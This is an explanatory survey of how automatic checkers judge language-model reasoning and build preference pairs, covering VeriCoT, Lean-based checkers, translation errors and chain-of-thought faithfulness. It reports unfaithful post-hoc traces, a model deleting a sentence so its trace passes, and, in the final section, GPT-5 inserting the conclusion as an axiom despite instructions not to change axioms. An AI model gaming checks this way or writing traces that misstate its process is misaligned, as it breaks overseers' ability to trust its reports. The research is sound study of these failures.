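# Preference pairs from verifier judgements, and whether verification tracks faithful reasoning

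## Reasoning traces, checkers and preference pairs

Preference training on verifier judgements is a method for improving the written reasoning of large language models. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and an automatic checker passes or fails each one. Developers then train the model to be more likely to write solutions like those that passed and less likely to write solutions like those that failed. Once the checker exists, nobody has to mark solutions by hand, which is slow and, in medicine or law, requires an expert.

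A model's written reasoning often improves its answer. People also read it as an account of how the model reached that answer, because text is far easier to audit than the numbers inside a neural network. Checkers are clearly relevant to the quality of the reasoning as an argument, but it is harder to establish whether passing a check, or training on many passed checks, makes the text a better account of the model's actual process.

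A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The steps it writes before its answer are its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and context $C$ and returns a trace $T$ and an answer $A$. Earlier models wrote a trace when the prompt contained worked examples or the words "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write one without such prompting.

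A step is a piece of the trace small enough to judge by itself, and the boundaries between steps are largely a matter of convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe simple rules, such as cutting at every sentence or blank line, and warn that the size of the pieces then varies with the format of the model's training data. Step size affects verdicts. If a sentence contains three inferences and one is wrong, a checker that works sentence by sentence rejects all three.

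### Kinds of checker

A checker, or verifier, is any automatic procedure that passes, fails or scores a step, a trace or an answer. The simplest is an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a known solution without using the trace. Developers who train on its output call that output a verifiable reward, which Wang and colleagues define as a reward from a simple deterministic function, usually binary and based on the outcome. The verdict is hard to dispute, but it requires a known solution and doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

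A symbolic step checker works on the trace itself. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the formula follows from the premises and the earlier steps. A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if the system can find no adequate premises for it, or if the system cannot translate it. The solver's check is exact, but a language model does the translation and the search for premises, and it can make mistakes in both.

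Learned step scorers, or process reward models, are language models with a small extra output layer that scores each step. Some are trained on human marks for individual steps, and others on estimates of how often solutions that continue from a given step reach the right answer. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each problem and simply labelled every step in a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They found that the scorer performed reasonably well. However, this method labels even a bad step 1 if the final answer is right, so the score is closer to a prediction that the final answer will be right than to a judgement that the step follows from the earlier ones.

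A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to evaluate reasoning. Developers may ask it to judge the whole trace, locate the first error, or judge a single step. It can handle material that no solver can, but its guarantees are weaker. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, accept judging by rubric as a fallback where no mechanical check exists and ask researchers to treat its evidence as weaker. Many working systems are hybrids. Feng and colleagues, for instance, can add a model judge to screen the premises their solver takes as given.

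### Preference pairs and the DPO objective

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, built such pairs using only an answer checker. They took 2,000 grade-school word problems and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, attempt each one up to five times to get one right and one wrong solution. The trace that led to the right answer became the chosen output, and the other became the rejected one.

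Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences, trains a model on pairs like these. Its starting point is an older objective from reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

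Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces output $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the same model from before preference training. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good $y$ is as a response to $x$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized.

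This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round and expressed the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. They then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one output beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since both outputs answer the same prompt, the awkward extra term cancels in the subtraction, and only log-ratios remain. With $\rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as shorthand for the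 log-ratio of an output, the DPO loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The chosen output is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The log-ratio $\rho$ compares the current model with the starting model, and is positive if training has made an output more likely and negative if less likely.

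Nikazad and Ramanujan set $\beta$ to 0.1. Before the first update, both log-ratios are zero, so the sigmoid term is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, the chosen trace has a log-ratio of 2 (about seven times as likely as before) and the rejected trace has one of −3 (about a twentieth as likely), the difference is 5. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, and since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, the loss has fallen to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

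This formula uses only the prompt, the two texts and their probabilities under two models. The checker affects it only by deciding which text is preferred and which is rejected.

In reinforcement learning on a checker's reward, the model writes new traces throughout training and the checker scores them, so the feedback follows the model as it changes. Standard DPO instead learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes it as efficient and stable but unable to adapt to the model's changing behaviour.

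### Four properties of a solution

A solution's answer is correct if it matches the truth. Its steps are valid if each follows from the premises and the earlier steps. The premises are grounded if the source text or accepted background knowledge supports them. The trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

People often confuse the criteria for judging reasoning traces, some of which look alike. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey illustrates the difference between grounding and validity with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because those figures lead to 1955. A trace can also reach a correct answer through invalid steps, and this happens often on hard problems. The survey cites a benchmark on which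 invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

A reader with the question, the trace and enough knowledge of the subject can in principle settle whether the trace has the other three properties, but faithfulness also depends on what happened inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

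Suppose a model writes its reasoning first: "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95." If internal paths like those in Claude had already determined the answer, and the model then wrote these lines to lead up to it, the trace would be unfaithful even though the derivation is correct.

Another model writes, "6 + 9 = 15, write 5. 3 + 5 = 8. The answer is 85." Suppose this model did work from its written steps, and got 85 by combining the 8 and the 5. Both equations are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them because the model left out the carried 1. The trace is therefore invalid, even though it accurately records how the model reached its wrong answer.

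| Property | What settles it | Trace ending in 95 | Trace ending in 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The true sum | Yes | No |
| Valid steps | The rules of arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Grounded premises | The numbers in the question | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful trace | The computation inside the model | No | Yes |

Any competent checker passes the 95 trace and fails the 85 trace. If the two became a preference pair, the unfaithful 95 trace would be the chosen one. A better checker would not help, because a model that did carry the 1 could have written the same words. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of synthetic tasks, also makes the point that a consistent chain alone cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact.

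There is evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) on five models of between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The probes used only the activations from just before the trace began, and predicted the model's final answer to two-choice questions with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found often flipped the answer, so the signal was more than a correlation. On logical deduction, however, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

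Other results support that exception. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models partway through grade-school mathematics problems and found that they were still computing the answer as they wrote. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a synthetic task with several candidate answers, and a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance (0.178 against 0.180). How early a model settles on an answer probably depends a good deal on whether it can answer the question without writing anything down.

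In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often correctness and faithfulness diverge. Two expert annotators labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers (23%) to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers (48%) to be faithful.

The labels need some care because the annotators could not observe the models' internal processes and relied on signs in the text. They attributed 57.71% of the unfaithful cases to "spurious reasoning chains", which include logical gaps and contradictions. A validity checker might catch many of these, but it would be much less likely to catch the 41.66% they classed as post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps rationalise an answer the model already had.

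### Three meanings of "faithful"

The literature is harder to follow because it uses "faithful" in at least three senses. The first is the one above, fidelity to the model's own process. The second is support from a source, so a summary is faithful if the document backs it up. Wang and colleagues observe that many researchers confuse these two. Their survey also describes a manual evaluation that used a third sense, in which a trace was faithful if both its answer and its process were correct, which makes faithfulness the same as validity.

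The third meaning of "faithfulness" is accuracy of translation, which comes up whenever a checker relies on formal logic. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests autoformalisation, the automatic translation of natural language into a formal language. Among other failures, it measures silent correction, in which the translator turns a faulty step into a sound formula. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) likewise concerns whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence it came from. Neither paper addresses whether a trace reflects the process behind an answer. Calling the second meaning "grounding" and the third "translation fidelity" reserves "faithfulness" for the relation between a trace and the model that wrote it.

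It is easy to mistake an invalid step for an unfaithful one. Feng and colleagues write that an invalid step in a trace with a correct answer "raises questions of LLM faithfulness". It may, if the model reached the right answer by a route the trace leaves out. But the model that wrote 85 was faithful throughout, even though it made an invalid step.

Training can also change behaviour that the checker never examined. Nikazad and Ramanujan trained a model with DPO on pairs from their answer checker, and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, a gain of about 12 problems in a test of 350 that could be due to chance. When asked to verify its own answers, the model flagged 67.8% of its wrong ones before training but only 44.7% afterwards, although no training pair had rewarded that change. This measures error recognition and is weak evidence about faithfulness. Still, it suggests assessing any checker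 separately for which of the four properties a pass verdict certifies and which of them training on pass verdicts improves, since the answers may differ.

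## How a symbolic checker judges a reasoning step

VeriCoT is a useful example because each of its verdicts has an exact definition. Feng and colleagues built it for questions that come with a source document, such as a tax statute or a set of medical abstracts. It takes the question, the document and a reasoning trace already split into steps. It goes through the steps in order and keeps a growing list of logical formulas that it treats as established.

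Write $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ for the list as it stands before step $i$, and $A \models B$ for "A entails B", which means that B is true in every situation where A is true. The list starts empty. At each step, VeriCoT does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula $F_i$ of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". If several attempts produce no usable formula, the verdict is "untranslatable" and VeriCoT moves on to the next step.
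2. A solver tests for contradiction. If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models \neg F_i$, the list already rules the step out. The verdict is "contradiction", and the step stays off the list.
3. The solver tests for entailment. If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models F_i$, the step passes and joins the list.
4. If the list neither rules the step out nor entails it, a language model looks for a missing premise $P_i$ in the question, the document or common knowledge. The step passes if $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \cup \{P_i\} \models F_i$. If it still doesn't follow, the verdict is "ungrounded".
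5. Optionally, a model judge reviews the premises that the search produced.

The solver is Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether a list of formulas entails another formula, one adds that formula's negation to the list. If the formulas in the new list cannot all be true together, the original list entails the formula. VeriCoT writes its formulas in SMT-LIB, an input language for such solvers that covers simple arithmetic as well as logic.

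Formulas for different steps must use the same names for the same things. If one formula used "birthYear" and the next used "yearBorn", Z3 would treat the two as unrelated and could not connect the steps. The translating model therefore first tries to express a step in terms that earlier steps introduced. If that fails, it declares new terms and tries again, up to three times.

To find premises, the model proposes several candidates in plain English and translates each one. VeriCoT discards any candidate that conflicts with the list and joins the rest into a single premise. Feng and colleagues added the optional judge because this filter removes only inconsistent candidates, so a premise such as "the sky is purple" could get through. The judge decides whether the document supports a premise drawn from it, or whether a premise from common knowledge is acceptable in context.

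### Charlie's eligibility for benefits

Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small legal question. The source document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The reasoning trace has four steps.

The first step restates the facts, and its translation is:

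$$F_1:\ \mathit{birthYear}(\mathit{charlie}) = 2005 \,\land\, \mathit{LivesWith}(\mathit{charlie}, \mathit{bob}) \,\land\, \mathit{Parent}(\mathit{bob}, \mathit{charlie})$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and". The list is empty, so nothing on it entails $F_1$. The model finds the same statement in the question and supplies it as the premise $P_1$, so the step passes.

The second step claims that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023:

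$$F_2:\ \mathit{age}(\mathit{charlie}, 2023) \le 18$$

The list contains a birth year but nothing about ages. The model supplies a premise from common knowledge, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year:

$$P_2:\ \forall x, y.\ \mathit{age}(x, y) \le y - \mathit{birthYear}(x)$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for all". Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

The third step states a rule, that a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. With $\exists$ for "there is" and $\rightarrow$ for "implies", the translation is:

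$$F_3:\ \forall x.\ \big(\mathit{age}(x, 2023) \le 18 \,\land\, \exists y.\ \mathit{LivesWith}(x, y) \land \mathit{Parent}(y, x)\big) \rightarrow \mathit{Qualifies}(x)$$

The document's actual rule, which becomes $P_3$, has "$< 21$" where $F_3$ has "$\le 18$". Anyone 18 or younger is also under 21, so $P_3$ entails the narrower $F_3$ and the step passes. The fourth step, $\mathit{Qualifies}(\mathit{charlie})$, follows from the list without any new premise.

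The trace is valid, and VeriCoT returns the verdict with the three premises, each marked as coming from the question, common knowledge or the document. A human reviewer can then read three short statements instead of searching the argument for its assumptions.

Suppose the second step had instead claimed that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report an inconsistency because $P_2$ contradicts the claim, and they repeat this in the version published at ICLR 2026. But $P_2$ only says that Charlie is no older than 18, so he could still be 15 or younger. Under their own algorithm, the verdict should be "ungrounded", because the claim is consistent with the list but doesn't follow from it, even with $P_2$ added.

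A contradiction would require a lower limit on Charlie's age. For example, a premise could state that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make him at least 17. The premise would also have to be on the list before VeriCoT reached the step, because VeriCoT tests for contradictions before it searches for premises.

The false step fails either way, but the rest of the trace would pass. The algorithm adds a step to the list even if it judges the step ungrounded, and a child who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the conclusion that Charlie qualifies still follows. The trace would therefore fail because of one bad step out of four, even though its answer is right.

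### What the four verdicts are about

The verdict "valid" applies to a whole trace. The other three apply to single steps, and a trace fails if any step receives one of them.

| Verdict | Condition | What it is a verdict about |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every step's formula follows from the premises and the earlier formulas | The translated argument, given premises that a language model supplied |
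| Contradiction | $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models \neg F_i$ | A clash between the translated step and the list so far |
| Ungrounded | $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \cup \{P_i\} \not\models F_i$ | The step, and also the model's search for premises |
| Untranslatable | No usable formula after repeated attempts | The step, and also the translator and the formal language |

All four labels concern the text and its translation, not the internal process of the model that wrote it. They also describe the text more narrowly than their names suggest. Feng and colleagues print one failed trace for each of the three types of failure, and all three reach the right answer.

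The ungrounded example comes from ProofWriter, a benchmark of artificial puzzles made of short facts and rules. The question is whether the mouse visits the rabbit. The trace contains a correct chain of reasoning: the mouse eats the tiger, so the tiger visits the mouse, so the mouse is big, and big things visit the rabbit. It also includes an incidental claim that no other animal eats anything. VeriCoT finds no support for this claim and fails the step.

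The remark is false, since the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT didn't find a contradiction because that fact wasn't on the list, as no earlier step had needed it. VeriCoT gives a contradiction verdict only when a step conflicts with what it has already collected, so a step can conflict with the source document without getting that verdict.

In the contradiction example, the question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The trace first includes a statement from the source that these channels admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. VeriCoT adds the background premise that the large therapeutic molecules in question are heavier than that. The trace then includes the claim that the channels admit these molecules, and the solver detects the contradiction.

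Given this verdict, the model wrote a new trace about Cx43, a connexin that the source describes as permeable to large molecules. Feng and colleagues report that the new trace passed, but the conflict remains. The premises are now that hemichannels admit nothing above 1,000 daltons, that Cx43 channels are hemichannels and admit macromolecules, and that macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. These can all be true only if Cx43 channels or macromolecules do not exist. Z3 permits that because no premise states that macromolecules exist. A set of premises can therefore be consistent in the solver's sense even when common knowledge makes it impossible.

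The example of an untranslatable step comes from a tax-law trace, which mentions in passing that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's formal language cannot express that something might be true. The model deleted the sentence, and the trace passed. The sentence was not faulty reasoning, and a careful lawyer might well have wanted to keep it.

### Detection results

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter questions, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from LegalBench-SARA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did the translating and searched for premises.

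The pass rate is the share of traces that VeriCoT finds valid. Precision is the share of those passed traces whose final answer is correct. The precision of a reasoning checker would normally be the share of passed traces that are sound, but measuring that would require someone to mark the steps, and these figures were calculated using only the answer key. The last column below is not in the paper but follows from its figures.

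| Benchmark | Pass rate | Precision | Passed and correct | Correct overall | Correct among failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 42.5% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 21.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 13.2% | 80.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, 75.8% of traces had the right answer, but only 42.5% had the right answer and also passed the checker, so 33.3% had the right answer but failed. Since 54.8% of all traces failed, about 61% of the failures had the right answer (33.3 divided by 54.8).

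Unsound steps can lead to a right answer, so 61% is not the rate at which VeriCoT wrongly fails good reasoning. The ProofWriter questions in this test had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and the mouse puzzle shows that a trace can include a false claim without making its conclusion wrong. Some of the failed traces were surely sound and others were flawed, but these figures can't separate the two. For the same reason, they can't show how many of the passed traces were sound.

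Feng and colleagues call a pass from VeriCoT a strong predictor of a correct answer. This holds on ProofWriter, where 94% of passed traces and 61% of failed ones reach the correct answer. The gap is smaller on BioASQ (84% to 80%) and on the legal questions (87% to 79%), and both of these gaps could be due to chance because only about 86 biomedical traces and 56 legal traces passed. VeriCoT may still be detecting flaws in those fields, but if so, the flaws have little bearing on whether the answer is right.

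Most passes depend on premises that the language model supplied. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the pass rate dropped to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on the legal questions. This is partly because ordinary prose leaves a great deal unsaid, but the solver's guarantee is still only as good as the premises. Model judges found that the source supported 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to it, depending on the benchmark, and that 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises were acceptable. These ratings are reassuring, though they also come from a language model.

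A high pass rate also doesn't by itself show that a checker judges reasoning well, because a checker that passed every trace would score 100%. VeriCoT passed more traces than the three alternatives in the comparison, which Feng and colleagues count in its favour. On ProofWriter, a simpler method that translated steps directly, without VeriCoT's search for premises, passed only 10.0% of traces, but 96.1% of those had the right answer.

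Feng and colleagues also showed the model the verdicts and asked it to revise the traces that had failed. Many more traces passed after revision, but accuracy changed little. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the legal questions, the pass rate rose from 15.2% to 25.2% and accuracy from 80.0% to 81.4%. The additional traces may have passed because they argued better for the same answers, or only because the model had removed sentences that VeriCoT could not handle, as in the tax-law example.

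### Checking in Lean

Other symbolic checkers differ in what they translate, when they check, and how much they leave to a model judge. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks mathematical reasoning in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. For each step, a language model writes a theorem that, if true, would justify the step. A second model, trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem, and Lean checks the attempts.

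A step ends in one of four states: it needs no verification, its translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or every proof attempt failed. None of these refutes the step. If every attempt failed, the step may be false, but the theorem may also misstate it or the prover may have been too weak to prove it. VeriCoT's contradiction verdict is stronger evidence against a step, because the solver has shown that the translated step is inconsistent with the list.

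A proof can also cover only part of a step. In one example from *Safe*, a shirt costs \$14.40 after a 60% reduction, and the step to check is that its original price was \$36. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and Lean confirms that the original price is 36. But the language model inferred "0.4 times the original" from "60% off" when it stated the assumptions, so Lean checked only the arithmetic.

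Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on 43,652 steps from solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The language model produced a well-formed Lean statement for 30,809 of them, and the prover proved 25,017 of those statements, or about 57% of all steps. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% belonged to solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. A single verdict is thus only weak evidence of whether the final answer is right.

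For this reason *Safe* does not reject a solution because of one failed step. A small neural network reads the sequence of states, without the text, and scores the whole solution. Liu and colleagues trained it on whether final answers were right, so the score predicts whether the answer is correct, although Lean's individual verdicts concern theorems. They then had Llama 3.1 8B write five solutions to each of 500 problems and used the score to pick one. The model got 49.1% right with a single attempt and 55.1% with this selection. Selecting with a learned step scorer gave 58.1%, and combining the two gave 60.0%.

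*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write its own Lean proofs for and against a claim, and Lean checks those proofs.

### Checking during generation

VeriCoT and *Safe* check a trace only after it is complete. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it, so it can catch an error before later steps build on it. The model must write every step in three parts: the facts it uses, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. This reduces the need to guess at missing premises.

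Each step then gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{score}(s_i) = \lambda\, R_{\text{fidelity}} + (1 - \lambda)\, R_{\text{verify}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances $R_{\text{fidelity}}$ against $R_{\text{verify}}$. $R_{\text{fidelity}}$, which a model judge helps determine, is 1 if the premises are grounded, the background assumptions are acceptable and the whole set is consistent, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{verify}}$ comes from Z3 and is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the premises refute it or the translation fails, and between 0 and 1 if Z3 can neither prove nor refute the conclusion. A step that scores below 0.8, or that pulls the running average below 0.5, goes back to the model with an explanation of what went wrong.

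After two failed attempts, LogicTrack accepts the best-scoring candidate so that the model can continue, which means a finished trace may contain steps that failed. With GPT-4o mini, averaged over eight benchmarks, 19% of steps remained unverified, down from 37% without LogicTrack. The share of questions with a correct answer and a fully verified trace rose from 21.5% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the checks help, because the gain in verified traces partly results from selecting steps with the same kind of verdict used to measure it.

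Hu and colleagues also tested each half of the score separately on tax-law questions. With the fidelity half alone, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points, but the share of unverified steps also rose, from 32.6% to 37.2%. With the solver half alone, accuracy rose by 12.9 points and the share of unverified steps fell to 15.8%. Accuracy improved by similar amounts even though the share of steps that passed the solver fell in the first case and rose in the second.

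### Compilable traces

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the reasoning trace into a form closer to a computer program. Each step lists its type, the earlier steps it depends on, and any change it makes to tracked variables, such as a robot's position. Ordinary code can then run the calculations, check that no step relies on a later one, and test whether constraints hold throughout. For deductions in words, a model judge is given the premises, the conclusion and the named rule of inference, and decides whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

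Unlike in VeriCoT, one language-model call extracts the facts and constraints from the problem before any model doing the translation has seen the trace. Otherwise, a translator that had read a faulty trace might leave out the constraint that the trace violates. In a small test, this separation raised accuracy on robot-planning problems from 88.4% to 94.7% but made little difference on family-relationship puzzles.

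In VeryTrace, a pass can rest mostly on executed code or mostly on a language model's opinion, depending on the subject. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, code carried out 80.7% of the checks on computations. On the family puzzles it carried out only 2.8%, and the model judge handled nearly all the rest.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker by itself on grade-school problems from ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people have marked the errors. It accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Unlike VeriCoT's precision, these rates are based on judgements of the reasoning itself.

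## How verdicts go wrong

A checker can accept an unsound step (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false fail). Symbolic checkers use programs such as Z3 and Lean, which are extremely reliable at judging proofs. They can still give a false pass when the translated statement means something different from the original step, because a correct proof of the translation doesn't show that the original step is sound.

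### Three failures of translation

*FaithformBench* distinguishes three ways a translation can fail. Error induction turns a valid step into a false formal statement. Silent correction turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. Semantic drift produces a formal statement that is true or false as it should be, but means something different from the original step.

Error induction, in which translation turns a valid step into a false one, leads to false fails. One valid step in the benchmark says that the cubes of the three solutions of $x^3 + 3x - 1 = 0$ add up to 3. Herald, a specialist model for translating mathematics into Lean, kept only the condition that the three numbers multiply to 1. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 also meet that condition, but their cubes add up to −1, so Lean accepted a proof that the translated step was false.

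Silent correction leads to false passes. In another problem, $x$ is a real number with $3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 5 = 45$. The researchers changed 45 to 51 to create an invalid step. Kimina, a second specialised translator, had correctly made $x$ a real number for the original step, but for the altered step it declared $x$ to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from a premise that cannot be true, so Lean accepted a proof that $3^{x+2} = 51$.

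The name "silent correction" is a little misleading, because the translator often doesn't correct anything. The right value replaces the wrong one in only one of the paper's eight printed examples, where the translator StepFun was given the claim that 2 × 54 = 118 and wrote a theorem with 108. In the other seven, the theorem is provable for some other reason. GPT-5.2 turned a false claim that a line segment is 12 units long into the statement 12 = 12. Qwen Plus translated a wrong factorisation using natural numbers, for which Lean rounds division down, so the fractions on both sides became 0. Claude Opus 4.7 used the same false equation as both a premise and the conclusion.

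Semantic drift doesn't affect the verdict on the step itself. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would produce perfect verdicts, even though its formulas wouldn't express what the steps mean. Drift can still lead to wrong verdicts on later steps in a system like VeriCoT, which uses each step's formula to judge the steps that follow.

### How often translators hide errors

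Most tests of autoformalisation use only correct statements, so they can't detect silent correction. *FaithformBench* splits 1,179 solutions that human experts had marked error-free into 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 then slightly changed each step with the aim of making it invalid. Three language models judged that 97.8% of these changes had worked, and human annotators largely agreed with GPT-5.2's judgements on a sample of 219.

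Eight systems translated both versions of every step, and a separate model tried to prove and to refute each translation. A proof of an altered step counted as a false pass, and a refutation of an original step counted as a false fail. Translations that the model could neither prove nor refute were not counted as errors, so the measured rates are minimums.

Four of the systems, Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, were small models specialised for this task. All four had high rates of silent correction and relatively few false fails. Goedel was the best at preserving valid steps and the only one to produce usable Lean for more than 90% of steps on the three hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets. It also had the most false passes on those three sets.

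The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of training. A model trained to write provable Lean statements may learn to produce one even when the original is wrong. A second test, in which a fixed rule inserted the errors instead of GPT-5.2, fits this explanation. These errors were probably easier to spot, and the share of Goedel's translations that could be proved rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets.

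However, part of the pattern arises because a translator that often fails to produce usable Lean has fewer chances to produce a false pass. This makes the weaker systems look better than they are. Four systems are also too few to establish a general trade-off.

The other four systems (Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) were general-purpose models, and all had lower rates of silent correction than the specialised translators. Claude and Gemini also made fewer errors overall than Goedel on every problem set. But their prompt told them not to correct mathematical mistakes and included examples of false statements translated exactly as written, so the difference may come partly from the instructions and partly from the models. Anyone building a checker can use the same instructions.

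### Gaming the translation

The failures above look like side effects of training or oversights. More worryingly, a capable model might distort a translation when it can't otherwise complete a proof. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, define "formalization gaming" as translation errors that allow a proof when a correct translation would not. The definition depends on the error's effect, so it doesn't require any claim about the model's intentions.

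One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with a few premises in English and a conclusion to classify as true, false or uncertain. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. In the main set-up, a model did all of this in one pass.

In some versions of the task, Kim and colleagues put pressure on the models by telling them to prove that a conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. A correct translation of consistent premises can support at most one of these, so two successful proofs would reveal a problem. In the version with the most pressure, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

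Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs, depending on the model and the version of the task. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the models could choose their answer, they reported "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When the requested answer was wrong, the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

Lean accepted proofs supporting 124 wrong answers. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, found a translation error in only 29 of them. The share was higher with the hint (17 of 49) than without it (12 of 75), so pressure may have had some effect, but the numbers are small.

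The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the task into two stages. One call translated the problem, and a second received the translation with instructions to add a proof without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. The judge examined 105 of these runs and found that GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom in 59. In another 17, it had added a piece of common knowledge, which is easier to defend. The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof.

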